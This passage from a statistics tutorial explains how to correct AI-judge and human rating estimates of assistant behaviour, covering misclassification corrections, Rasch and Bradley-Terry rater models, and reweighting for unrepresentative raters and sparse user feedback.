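θ = (*p* + *c* − 1) / (*s* + *c* − 1)

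Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. If a judge with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9 flags 30% of replies, the true rate is (0.30 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.20 / 0.70, or about 29%. The raw figure is nearly right only because the missed cases and the false alarms almost cancel. They don't cancel at other rates:

| Share flagged | True rate |
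|---|---|
| 12% | 3% |
| 30% | 29% |
| 60% | 71% |

Raw rates therefore make models look more alike than they are. When the judge flags 12%, most of the flags are false alarms. If the judge flagged only 5%, the formula would give a negative rate, which would suggest that the specificity is higher than 0.9 or that chance lowered the flag rate.

The denominator is again *J*. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) requires the judge to flag real cases more often than other cases, so *J* must be above 0. A judge only slightly better than chance meets this condition, but dividing by a small *J* magnifies every error in the other numbers.

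### Confidence intervals for a corrected rate

Analysts usually estimate sensitivity and specificity from transcripts that people have also labelled, and this adds uncertainty. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, include it in the variance of the corrected rate:

variance = [ *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − θ)² *c*(1 − *c*)/*m*₀ + θ² *s*(1 − *s*)/*m*₁ ] / (*s* + *c* − 1)²

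Here *n* is the number of transcripts that only the judge reads, and people have labelled *m*₁ real cases and *m*₀ others. With 1,000 transcripts and 100 labels of each kind, the corrected 29% has a 95% interval of about ±7.9 points, compared with an apparent ±2.8 points for the raw 30%. Even with unlimited judged transcripts, the interval would shrink only to ±6.8 points, because the rest of the uncertainty comes from the human labels.

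Lee and colleagues tested their interval, which includes small-sample adjustments, on simulated judges. The interval contained the true rate about 95% of the time, while intervals around the raw rate almost never did. On votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between two anonymous models' replies, it contained six models' true win rates in 95% to 99% of trials.

A wide interval raises the question of whether the judge is worth using at all. The 200 people's labels could instead provide a direct estimate:

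| Estimate from 200 human labels and 1,000 judged transcripts | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±6.3 points |
| Corrected judge rate | ±7.9 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±4.9 points |

In this example, the corrected judge is less precise than the human labels alone. Lee and colleagues show that if a judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85% for the correction to improve on using the human labels directly, however many transcripts the judge labels. None of the seven judges they examined on Chatbot Arena met the general version of this condition, though GPT-4.1 mini did on an easier benchmark.

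*Prediction-powered inference* uses both sources. It starts from the rate in the human labels and adjusts it according to whether the judge flags more in the other transcripts than in the labelled ones:

rate = human rate + λ × (judge's rate on the other transcripts − judge's rate on the labelled ones)

A version called PPI++ chooses λ to minimize the variance of the estimate. If the judge is useless, λ is close to zero and the estimate relies almost entirely on the human labels. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) finds this approach more efficient than the Rogan-Gladen correction for yes-or-no judgments.

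Prediction-powered inference and direct human estimates need labels from a random sample of the replies being studied, but the Rogan-Gladen correction does not. When Lee and colleagues simulated labelled sets in which the behaviour was rarer or more common than in the test set, the correction stayed unbiased, while the alternatives became biased. This makes it the natural choice when the only labelled transcripts come from a collection enriched for the behaviour.

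The formula above assumes that transcripts are independent, which they may not be. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide which of 65,704 pairs of comments in scientific reviews were similar. On pairs that people had labelled, GPT-5.4 correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar pairs. Because pairs about the same paper resemble one another, the researchers calculated the interval by repeatedly redrawing whole papers at random, along with the two error rates. With ratings of assistants, one would redraw users or scenarios, keeping each one's transcripts together.

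### When the judge errs more on one model

These corrections with shared error rates assume that a judge is equally accurate on every model. Suppose that Models A and B both flatter in 20% of replies. A judge catches 80% of the flattering replies from either model, but wrongly flags 10% of A's other replies and 20% of B's, perhaps because B writes more warmly. The judge therefore flags 24% of A's replies and 32% of B's. Correcting both with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9 gives 20% for A and 31% for B, which widens a false gap from 8 points to 11.

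Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this with real judges. Two judges marked answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to biology questions with known answers. Gemma was in fact 4.8 points more accurate. One judge, Mistral Large, had a *J* of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, so it could hardly tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. These are the estimates of Gemma's lead based on that judge:

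| Method | Estimate, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge rates | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Correction with shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Correction with separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++ with separate labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Assuming shared error rates made a wrong estimate much worse and gave an interval far from the true value. Using separate rates removed the false confidence but left an interval too wide to be useful. PPI++ got the direction right but overestimated the lead, and its interval still excluded the true value.

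Fiedler recommends estimating *J* separately for each model and reporting the difference with its interval. A clear difference rules out shared error rates, but the lack of one doesn't make it safe to assume them. On mathematics questions, for example, the interval for Mistral Large's difference in *J* included zero. Gemma was actually 0.3 points more accurate than the other model, but the correction with shared rates put it 8.9 points behind, with an interval from −15.6 to −3.0.

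Dawid-Skene has the same weakness when it uses one confusion matrix per rater for all AI models, because this assumes that a rater's error rates are the same for every model. Giving each rater a separate matrix for each model removes that assumption, but leaves more parameters to estimate and fewer transcripts for estimating each one. Shrinking a rater's matrices towards one another is a reasonable compromise. With separate matrices, the yes and no labels can also switch for one model but not another, so the analyst must check their orientation for every model.

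## Graded scores, comparisons and rater severity

On a ten-point scale, a full confusion matrix has 90 error rates per rater, more than can be estimated reliably from most sets of ratings. The *many-facet Rasch model* uses only one number per rater, severity, and can add a few more if there are enough data. Georg Rasch devised the original model for tests with right and wrong answers. In 1989 Linacre extended it to raters and other influences on a score, known as facets.

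### The yes-or-no case

Suppose that raters answer yes or no to the question "Is this reply candid?" The model is

logit(probability of yes) = θ − δ − ρ

Here θ is the reply's *trait level*, in this case how candid it is. The criterion's difficulty, δ, is the trait level at which a rater of zero severity is equally likely to say yes or no, and ρ is the rater's severity. All three are in logits.

Suppose a reply has a trait level of 1 and a threshold of 0. If Ruth's severity is 1, the sum is 1 − 0 − 1 = 0 logits, so she says yes half the time. If Paul's severity is −1, the sum is 1 − 0 − (−1) = 2 logits, so he says yes about 88% of the time.

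This equation lets an analyst estimate the gap in severity between two raters from their disagreements alone, without knowing the replies' trait levels. When Ruth and Paul disagree about a reply, the odds that Paul is the one who said yes are e^(1 − (−1)) = e², or about 7.4 to 1. The reply's trait level cancels out, so Paul is the one who says yes in 88% of their disagreements, whether the replies are candid or fawning.

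### Graded scales

For a graded scale, the model applies the same equation to each step between neighbouring scores:

ln(P(score *k*) / P(score *k* − 1)) = θ − δᵢ − ρⱼ − τₖ

where *i* is the criterion, *j* is the rater, and τₖ is the extra threshold for the step up to score *k*. On a four-point scale with thresholds of −1.5, 0 and 1.5, the same reply would get these scores:

| Rater | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Average |
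|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth (severity 1) | 9% | 41% | 41% | 9% | 2.5 |
| Paul (severity −1) | 0.1% | 5% | 36% | 59% | 3.5 |

Paul's average is a full point higher, and in the model the whole difference comes from severity. The gap is smaller for excellent replies because neither rater can score above the top of the scale. For a reply with a trait level of 4, Ruth would average 3.8 and Paul almost 4.0, so subtracting a point from all of Paul's scores would penalize the best replies.

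Criterion difficulty works the same way as severity. If honesty is 1 logit harder than politeness, a reply needs an extra logit to have the same chance of a high score for honesty as for politeness.

### Setting the zero

Adding 1 to every trait level and every severity leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The ratings therefore determine only the differences between these values, and the analyst has to choose the zero. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) sets the average severity to zero. If the whole panel is severe, this choice makes the raters look normal and the replies look worse than they are.

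A human reference can serve as the zero instead. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, tried both choices in an audit of judges that score essays. The choice didn't change the judges' order or the distances between them, but only the human reference supported claims that a judge was stricter than people. A third option is to fix the trait levels and difficulties at values from an earlier study, which puts new raters on that study's scale.

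### Centrality and halo

*Centrality* is a rater's tendency to avoid the ends of the scale. It lowers good models' scores and raises bad models' scores, so a correction for severity can't remove it. The usual solution is to give each rater their own thresholds. A central rater's thresholds are far apart, so the middle scores cover a wider range. If Ruth's thresholds were −3, 0 and 3, she would give the reply in the example a 1 or a 4 5% of the time, instead of 18%. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish therefore measure centrality by the standard deviation of a rater's thresholds, with larger values meaning more centrality.

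*Halo* is the effect of a rater's general impression on their scores for every criterion. Analysts look for it in the *residuals*, the differences between the actual scores and the scores the statistical model predicts. If Ruth scores a reply unexpectedly high on honesty, warmth and clarity, she probably just liked it. Analysts measure her halo as the average correlation between her residuals on different criteria. This measure misses any impression that all the raters share, because the statistical model treats it as part of the trait level.

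Halo also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Five scores that all come from one impression carry little more information than one score, but the statistical model treats them as five independent scores.

### Fit statistics

Fit statistics compare the size of a rater's residuals with the size the model predicts. *Outfit* divides each squared residual by its expected variance and averages the results. *Infit* divides the sum of the squared residuals by the total expected variance, which gives less weight to unexpected scores on very good or very bad replies. Both should be near 1. A value well above 1 indicates an erratic rater, and one well below 1 indicates scores more predictable than the model implies. Cong and colleagues use the conventional range of 0.5 to 1.5.

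Outfit and infit can differ greatly. Suppose that a rater judges 20 replies, and that for 19 of them a yes and a no are equally likely. The last reply has a 98% chance of a yes, but the rater says no. That one answer raises outfit to 3.4, while infit is 1.2. The answer may be a slip, so the analyst should read the reply before dismissing the rater.

Residuals can also show which cases are hard to judge. Cong and colleagues had 17 small language models, with up to 14 billion parameters, score 1,600 news summaries on four criteria. They fitted one Rasch model to these scores and another to the scores of eight people. The trait levels from the two fits correlated at 0.37. The average sizes of the residuals for each summary and criterion correlated at only 0.15, so the cases that were hard for the language models tended to differ from those that were hard for people. Consistency with the article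 was harder for the language models to score than for people, and coherence was easier.

Comparing only the larger judges with the three expert raters raised the rank correlation for quality to 0.69, but the correlation for residuals was still only 0.09. An evaluator who sends difficult cases to people therefore shouldn't choose those cases only by how much the judges disagree.

### From replies to a disposition

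In these equations, each reply has its own trait level. A model's disposition is a tendency over many replies, and the simplest way to estimate it is to average the trait levels of the model's replies, as Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish did with summaries. If every rater gives a reply the top score, a higher trait level always fits better, so that reply has no finite estimate to average unless the analyst adds a prior or another restriction.

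The alternative is to add a level to the statistical model:

trait level of a reply = model's disposition + scenario effect + deviation of this reply

Including the deviation term also gives a more realistic margin of error. Suppose a model's replies typically deviate from its disposition by 1 logit. Even with perfect ratings, ten replies leave a typical error of 1/√10, or 0.32 logits, in the estimated disposition. Adding more raters for the same ten replies won't reduce this error. Without the deviation term, an analysis would treat 50 ratings of ten replies as 50 separate pieces of evidence about the model.

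*Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin, 2026) includes a similar term for the particular way each subject responds to each item. Its method also separates the part describing how ratings arise from the part describing how the trait varies among subjects.

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) assigns the trait level to the AI model itself. It treats language models as test-takers, prompts as test questions and safe responses as correct answers. The equation has no term for the rater, so any bias in deciding which responses were safe remains in the results.

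### Raters who discriminate differently

The Rasch model assumes that all raters are equally good at telling strong replies from weak ones. Other *item-response models*, the broader family to which it belongs, give each rater a *discrimination*, α:

logit(probability of yes) = αⱼ(θ − δ − ρⱼ)

Consider two raters with zero severity and a criterion with a threshold of 0:

| Discrimination | Says yes to a good reply (θ = 1) | Says yes to a poor reply (θ = −1) |
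|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 12% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 38% |

The first rater's answers are much more informative, and this kind of model gives them more weight. Mignemi and colleagues argue that it is often unrealistic to assume raters are equally consistent. Their version splits discrimination into a part for the criterion and a part for the rater, and lets each rater be harsher on some subjects than on others. It can also estimate whether a rater's standards depend on the previous subject or discrimination changes during a long session.

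A drawback of adding discrimination is that the gap between two raters may no longer be one number. The first rater in the table is more generous than the second with good replies but harsher with poor ones. Sachdeva and Boudol defend the stricter Rasch tradition, in which data must fit the model. If a rater doesn't fit, the researcher should find out what is wrong with the rater, the question or the definition of the trait, instead of adding a parameter to account for the misfit.

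That is good advice for someone still designing a questionnaire, but someone analysing existing ratings can't change the questions and may lose accuracy by treating careful and careless raters alike. Fitting both models is a useful check, since a ranking that depends on the choice of model needs more data.

Researchers can also study discrimination itself. In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) use a model for graded scores to test whether a judge measures consistently when its prompt is reworded, and whether its measurements match people's.

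### Correcting the scores of 19 summarizers

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied the many-facet Rasch model to the OpenAI summaries, which 15 raters scored on four criteria. Agreement was modest, with weighted kappas between 0.31 and 0.50. Three raters were consistently lenient and three were mostly severe. One of the severe raters, Rater 10, also stood out for centrality, the tendency to give scores near the middle of the scale.

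Adjusting for the raters changed the order of the leading systems. A model called T5 had the highest raw average among the AI systems, followed by one trained on human-written news summaries and then one trained on human feedback. After adjustment, two systems trained on human feedback came first, ahead of T5 and even the human-written summaries. Severe raters, including Rater 10, had scored one of these two systems. The weakest systems stayed near the bottom under every method.

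The new order is uncertain because the researchers fitted the model separately for each of the 19 systems, and each fit has its own zero. If the average severity is zero in every fit, a system that only lenient raters scored will keep the advantage of their leniency, just as it would in a raw average. A single fit that included the system as another facet would have given a common zero, but the data did not identify its parameters. The researchers don't explain how they aligned the 19 scales, and there is no outside standard to show which order is correct. They describe the results as a proof of concept.

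The separate fits also gave the same rater different severities for different systems. Raters may have favoured some systems, or there may have been too few ratings of each system to estimate severity reliably.

### Agreement on a scale that does not work

Sachdeva and Boudol tested nine language models on social media comments that 11,143 people had rated for hate speech. The raters answered ten questions about each comment, from whether it is disrespectful to whether it calls for genocide. Severity here means reluctance to choose the more hateful answer, so the most "severe" rater is the most tolerant of the comments.

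On the human scale, all nine language models had lower severity than the median person, so they reported hatefulness more readily. GPT-5.4's severity was −0.18 and Llama 3.3 70B's was −1.27, so Llama's odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighbouring answers were about three times GPT-5.4's.

For the questions on dehumanization, violence and genocide, the language models' thresholds were out of order, a problem that agreement statistics had not shown. Moving from "agree" to "strongly agree" should require a more hateful comment than moving from "neither" to "agree". In a simple case with three answers and thresholds of 1 and then −1, the middle answer is never the most likely one, and even a comment exactly midway between the extremes gets it only 16% of the time.

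Krippendorff's alpha for the violence question was nevertheless 0.758, higher than the 0.697 among people. The agreement figures come from 70 comments and the thresholds from 5,990, but the two results are compatible. Judges who all answer "strongly agree" for the same comments and "strongly disagree" for the rest will agree very well while using only two of the five answers. The usual remedy is to merge answers. The collection's creators had already reduced these three questions to yes or no when they analysed people's ratings.

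Sachdeva and Boudol also added interaction terms, which show where a rater departs from its usual severity. The language models applied the general label of hate speech more readily than their severities predicted, but reported dehumanization, violence and genocide less readily. One comment described violence against disabled people. About 88% of both people and language models labeled it violent, while 75% of people and 11% of language models labeled it genocidal.

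Reversing the order of the questions made four of the nine language models significantly less likely to report hatefulness. For GPT-OSS 120B, the odds of choosing the more hateful answer fell by 46%.

The same kind of term can detect favouritism towards an AI model. Sachdeva and Boudol used it to test whether language models treat comments about some groups differently, and found significant differences in 82 of 126 combinations of rater and group. To apply it to ratings of assistants, the analyst would replace the group with the assistant and would need trait levels from some other source, such as trusted raters. Otherwise, a bias that all the raters share would count as a real difference between the assistants.

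### An audit of twelve essay judges

Sunkavalli specified the hypotheses and tests before collecting data, which prevents a researcher from choosing the analysis that gives the best result. Twelve language models scored 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam, three times each, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Eleven of them also scored 1,400 essays in English. The whole study cost about $460.

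On average, Llama 3.3 70B scored the Brazilian essays 30 points higher than people did, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored them 189 points lower. Severity doesn't affect a correlation, so the judges' correlations with the human scores could still be similar despite this spread of 219 points. They were all between 0.47 and 0.56.

On the English essays, the two trained raters who scored each set differed in their averages by about 1% of the scale, while the eleven judges' averages spanned 15% to 33% of it. The gap is partly because a range over eleven judges tends to be wider than one over two people. Standard deviations avoid this problem, and the judges' was still 8 to 15 times as large. When Sunkavalli reworded the instructions, the judges' order of severity stayed much the same in Portuguese, but much less so in English.

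#### Calibrating a judge

The simplest correction is to have both people and the judge score some essays, then remove the average difference. Using 100 such essays reduced the typical error from 191 points to 160, and using ten reduced it to 167. Most of the error remained because judges and people also disagreed about which essays were better.

The correction mattered more for pass-or-fail decisions. With a pass mark of 600, one severe judge, Amazon's Nova Lite, failed 56% of all the essays although their human scores were high enough to pass. Calibration reduced this to 10%, but the judge then wrongly passed another 16%, so it still misjudged about a quarter of the essays.

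A single correction for severity may also be too simple, because judges may be harsher on strong essays than on weak ones. The judges scored the weakest fifth of the Brazilian essays 62 points higher than people had, and the strongest fifth 216 points lower. Some of this difference is an artefact, because essays reach the top fifth partly through lucky human scores. Sunkavalli therefore used one human rater to sort the English essays by quality and another to measure the judges' severity. The pattern clearly persisted in two of the four English essay sets, disappeared in one and reversed in the other.

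Severity did not demonstrably change which judges agreed best with people. The largest reversal after adjustment was 0.029 in weighted kappa, but chance alone could produce a difference of 0.107, so the test could have missed small reversals.

#### Halo

Sunkavalli's planned test suggested that judges had more halo than trained people. The average correlation between residuals was 0.26 for judges and 0.15 for people, but the judges had scored the Brazilian essays and the people had scored the English ones. When judges scored two sets of English essays on the same criteria as the people, the judges showed less halo. In the first set, the judges' median halo was 0.19, while the human raters' values were 0.36 and 0.47. In the second, the judges' median was 0.37, and the human raters' values were 0.53 and 0.59.

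The human values had been between 0.00 and 0.26 when Sunkavalli fitted the model to people alone. In the joint fit, the eleven judges presumably dominate the estimate of each essay's quality. A person who likes an essay more than the judges do will then have high residuals on every criterion, which looks like halo. Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved. Asking a judge for each criterion in a separate request reduced the median halo from 0.31 to 0.16 among the cheaper judges.

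#### New versions of a judge

All five changes of version altered severity by more than chance would explain:

| Change of judge | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

Someone who scored one assistant with Sonnet 4.5 and the assistant's successor with Sonnet 4.6 could mistake the effect of changing judges for a decline in the assistant. All these judges ran on Amazon's servers, so Amazon's software could cause part of a difference in scores between judges.

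Sunkavalli expected severity to change while agreement with people stayed about the same, but agreement changed too in four of the five cases. A more direct check is to have both versions score the same essays. Twenty essays were enough to detect four of the five changes with a probability of at least 86%, but the 19-point change needed about 100. Keeping a judge's old version isn't always possible, since one of the twelve became unavailable during the study.

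### Pairwise comparisons

Asking which of two replies is better removes severity altogether, because it affects both replies equally. The standard method for such data is the *Bradley-Terry model*, published in 1952:

P(Model A beats Model B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*s*A − *s*B)))

where *s* is a model's score in logits. Suppose that Models A, B and C have scores of 1, 0 and −1. A beats B 73% of the time, B beats C 73% of the time, and A beats C 88% of the time. The last figure follows from the other two, so the method can rank A and C even if nobody has compared them directly. It needs a chain of comparisons that connects all the models. As with Rasch models, only differences between scores are identifiable, and a model that wins every comparison has no finite score.

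The basic version treats all judges as equally good. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, multiply the difference between the scores by a reliability γ for each judge:

P(judge *k* prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−γₖ(*s*A − *s*B)))

If A is 1 logit better than B, a judge with a reliability of 2 prefers it 88% of the time, and one with a reliability of 0.5 does so 62% of the time. A judge with a reliability of 0 is guessing. Doubling all the scores and halving all the reliabilities would leave the probabilities unchanged, so Xu and colleagues fix the average score at zero and the average logarithm of the reliabilities at zero. They also require reliabilities to be positive, which rules out a solution that reverses the whole ranking. If all the models were equally good, every judge would choose each model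 in a pair 50% of the time, and reliability could not be estimated from the data.

Ignoring these differences leads to errors that more data can't remove. The two judges in the example prefer A in 75% of cases on average. The basic model would then predict that an AI model with twice A's lead wins 90% of the time, but with these judges it would win 86%. In simulations by Xu and colleagues, the basic model's 95% intervals contained the true scores less and less often as comparisons accumulated, because the intervals narrowed around the wrong values. The extended model's intervals continued to contain the true scores close to 95% of the time.

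Those simulations assigned judges and pairs evenly. With enough data, the basic model should then still get the order right, since better AI models win more often in total. The order is more likely to be wrong when unreliable judges see some pairs more often than others.

Xu and colleagues also ranked 20 older models using conversations from Chatbot Arena and ten AI judges. The rank correlation with a ranking based on people's votes was 0.996 when the method accounted for each judge's reliability and 0.970 when it didn't. GPT-4 rose from third to first, as most people would have expected at the time. But its score was 0.728 and Claude-v1's was 0.725, with almost identical intervals, so the method had not really separated them.

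They also report that the intervals were about 5% shorter on average. But the scores covered a range about a third narrower, so the intervals became wider relative to the distances between models, and their shorter length doesn't show greater precision.

A judge gets a high reliability when its choices fit the scores estimated from the whole panel. If most of the panel prefers flattery, the judges that prefer it most consistently will get the most weight. A single reliability value per judge also can't represent a preference for a particular model, such as the judge's own.

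### Too few models

Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) raise a more basic objection in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* Item-response methods were developed for tests with thousands of test-takers, while AI benchmarks usually have few models and many questions. The models' abilities may also form clusters instead of following a normal distribution. The researchers simulated 18,000 conditions based on six benchmarks and compared four ways of estimating item-response parameters. Traditional methods could become too slow to use on large benchmarks. Faster ones could give unreliable rankings and question statistics when there were few models or their abilities were not normally distributed.

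Speed is less of a problem for ratings, because a panel of raters usually produces far less data than a benchmark. The shortage of models is more serious, since many comparisons include only a handful of assistants. But the precision of a rater's estimated severity depends mainly on how many of the same replies other raters also scored. With 300 shared replies, two assistants can be enough to estimate severity well, but they are too few to show how dispositions vary among assistants in general, or whether a rater who favours one of them would also favour similar ones.

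A large number of models can also be misleading, because many of them may be closely related. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) analyses 1,000 entries from a public leaderboard on a multiple-choice test of knowledge. The entries cover 869 distinct models but only 50 combinations of model family and size. When the entries were split randomly in half, the question difficulties from the two halves had a correlation of 0.992. However, both halves would have contained many closely related models, so the correlation is little evidence of how the questions would work for a new family.

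Priors can compensate for some of the shortage. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* analyzes results from 192 language models on more than 5,000 questions and uses priors to keep discrimination estimates from becoming extreme. It also selects the 25 questions with the highest discrimination in one fit and checks how much of that discrimination remains in a second, because some questions would look excellent in a single fit by luck. The same check is needed when selecting the best judges from a large panel.

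### Estimation with few ratings per reply

*Joint maximum likelihood* estimates a separate trait level for every reply together with the raters' severities. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* avoids this method because each additional test-taker adds another unknown, as each additional reply does with ratings. If two raters each give a yes or a no to every reply, the method doubles the gap between their severities. For Ruth and Paul, the estimated gap would be 4 logits instead of 2, however many replies they shared. The distortion shrinks as the number of ratings per reply grows. Cong and colleagues estimated everything jointly, but the distortion should have been small because they had 68 judge ratings for each summary.

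*Marginal maximum likelihood* avoids the problem by estimating the distribution of trait levels instead of each level separately. It usually assumes that this distribution is normal, and *How Common Are Estimated Latent-Distribution Departures From Normality?* (2026) warns that this choice can affect both the question statistics and the final scores. A normal distribution fits poorly if, for example, most replies are candid and a few are extremely fawning. Mignemi and colleagues estimate the shape from the data, which requires enough subjects to reveal it. For a panel of about five raters, they recommend giving each rater a separate prior instead of estimating a distribution of raters.

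### Few criteria and thin overlap

The Rasch model usually treats all the criteria as measures of one trait. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish tested this assumption on their four criteria and found that a single trait fitted well, though they acknowledge that four criteria are too few for a strong test. A halo effect would also make the criteria look like one trait, because a rater who scores everything by general impression produces highly correlated scores. Honesty and warmth can conflict, so it is safer to estimate them separately and then check whether the estimates agree.

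When raters have few items in common, every severity estimate is less certain. Supporters of severity adjustment reply that raw averages do even worse with sparse data. *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (2026) reports simulations in which averages failed when many results were missing and tasks differed greatly in difficulty, while an item-response model recovered the true order. The simulated data followed the same kind of model, so real ratings would be a harder test. An analyst can make such a simulation more relevant by using the actual rating plan and adding some favouritism or halo effects, then check whether the method still recovers the known scores.

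In Sunkavalli's audit, where every judge scored every essay, the Rasch model and plain averages ranked the judges in the same order of severity. Adjusting for severity has the most influence when raters score different replies, which is also when the estimates are least certain. If the adjustment reverses the order of two AI models and the raters share only a few replies, collecting more shared ratings will help establish the correct order more than using a more elaborate statistical model.

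## Correcting for who happened to rate

Adjusting for severity puts raters on a common scale, but it doesn't make them representative. The raters may differ from the people whose views matter, as when students rate an assistant that mostly pensioners use. The rated conversations may also differ from the rest, because an angry or delighted user is more likely to press a feedback button than one who got an ordinary answer. The standard corrections work fairly well for unrepresentative raters but often fail for volunteered feedback, because the decision to rate can depend on what the analyst wants to measure.

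### Post-stratification

Suppose that 60% of younger raters and 30% of older raters call a model warm. If 80% of the raters are young, the overall figure is 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 30% = 54%. If only 40% of the population is young, the figure for the population is 0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 30% = 42%. This reweighting is *post-stratification*:

population rate = sum over groups of (group's share of the population × rate among the group's raters)

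More ratings from the same mix of people would only make the 54% more precise. With 100 raters, the correction gives 60% of the weight to the older group, whose rate comes from just 20 people, so the 95% interval widens from about ±10 points to ±13.

The analyst has to decide which population the estimate should represent. A regulator may care about all adults, while a company may care about its own users. If 70% of those users are young, the company's figure is 51%. Reweighting also assumes that, within each group, the people who rated resemble those who didn't. Older people who join an online panel are probably more comfortable with computers than others their age, and reweighting can't correct for that difference.

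### Multilevel regression for small groups

Each added characteristic multiplies the number of groups. Three age groups, four ethnic groups and three political groups make 36 combinations, so 200 ratings of a model leave fewer than six for each combination, and probably none for some. *Multilevel regression* estimates the effect of each characteristic from all the ratings together:

logit(probability of "warm") = average + age effect + ethnicity effect + politics effect

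Partial pooling pulls the effects of small groups towards zero. This protects against flukes, but it can hide a small group that really is unusual. The analyst then predicts a rate for every combination, including the empty ones, and weights the predictions by population shares. Pollsters use this method to estimate opinion in individual states from national surveys.

### HUMAINE

*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR, combines these methods in a framework called HUMAINE. The researchers work for Prolific, which finds participants for research, and recruited 23,404 people in the US and UK through its platform. They filled quotas for 22 overlapping groups, each defined by country and by age, ethnicity or political affiliation.

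Each participant chose a topic and sent the same messages to two unnamed models for at least three turns. The participant then picked a winner or declared a tie on four qualities and overall. The study compared 28 models this way.

Petrova and colleagues used a version of the Bradley-Terry model that allows ties. Each AI model had an overall score, plus adjustments for the rater's age, ethnicity and politics. They weighted these adjustments by census shares. The adjustments are added together, so the method can't represent, for example, young conservatives who differ from what their age and politics separately predict.

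Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 models. Age divided raters the most. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first in the US and second in the UK among people aged 18 to 34, but fifth and tenth among those aged 55 and over. Chance also affects ranks, especially among the lower-ranked models, many of which the study couldn't tell apart. But the groups had similar numbers of comparisons, so chance alone is unlikely to explain why age mattered about twice as much as the other characteristics.

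The reason for the age difference is less clear. Because participants chose their own topics, the age groups didn't rate the same conversations. Older people may have had different tastes, or they may have asked about different things. The distinction matters little for predicting which model the public would prefer in conversations of its own choosing, but it matters a great deal for a claim about the model's disposition.

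Participants declared a tie in 10% of overall comparisons but in 65% of comparisons on trust, ethics and safety. The models may have been equally trustworthy, or the conversations may have given people little evidence to judge by, since 71.5% were requests for information. Reweighting raters can't make up for conversations that reveal little about these qualities, and Petrova and colleagues recommend scenarios designed to bring them out.

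### Weighting by the chance of feedback

Most companies rely on the few users who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down instead of recruiting raters. Suppose users rate 100 of 1,000 coding conversations and 20 of 1,000 poetry conversations. If 80% of the coding ratings and 30% of the poetry ratings are positive, the raw share of positive ratings is 86 out of 120, or 72%.

*Inverse-probability weighting* weights each rating by 1 divided by its chance of being given. A coding rating counts as 10 conversations and a poetry rating as 50, which brings the estimate down to 55%. When the chance depends only on topic, as here, this gives the same result as post-stratification by topic. Large weights, like the 50 for poetry, make the estimate noisy.

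The analyst can calculate these chances only from facts available for every conversation, such as its topic or length. Whether the user was satisfied isn't one of them, because the analyst learns this only from users who respond. Suppose that 1,000 conversations on one topic bring 24 thumbs-up and 36 thumbs-down. Each row of this table fits those counts perfectly:

| Satisfied users | Share of satisfied users who respond | Share of dissatisfied users who respond |
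|---|---|---|
| 40% | 6% | 6% |
| 60% | 4% | 9% |
| 80% | 3% | 18% |

There are two equations and three unknowns:

thumbs-up per conversation = *q* × *r*₊

thumbs-down per conversation = (1 − *q*) × *r*₋

Here *q* is the share of satisfied users, and *r*₊ and *r*₋ are the response rates of satisfied and dissatisfied users. Post-stratification and inverse-probability weighting both assume that the two response rates are equal, as in the first row. The share *q* is not identifiable, so more conversations of the same kind wouldn't help. Without any assumption about response rates, the counts show only that *q* is between 2.4% and 96.4%.

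Complaints may instead make flattery look rarer than it is, because users who enjoy it have little reason to report it.

### Adding assumptions about response rates

An analyst can resolve the ambiguity by bringing in outside knowledge of how often people respond. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, do this with a hierarchical Bayesian model:

1. Software groups the conversations by topic.
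2. For each topic, the analyst counts the conversations, the ratings and the positive ratings.
3. The statistical model estimates the share of satisfactory replies and both response rates for each topic, with partial pooling between topics.
4. The analyst averages the topics according to their share of all conversations, not their share of the ratings.

Under the priors, about 7% of satisfied users give feedback, and dissatisfied users are about 2.5 times as likely to. Both figures are loose, with typical ranges of 4–11% and 1.4–4.6 times. The prior on quality is vague. The method also assumes that feedback is honest and that, within a topic, the chance of feedback depends only on whether the reply was satisfactory.

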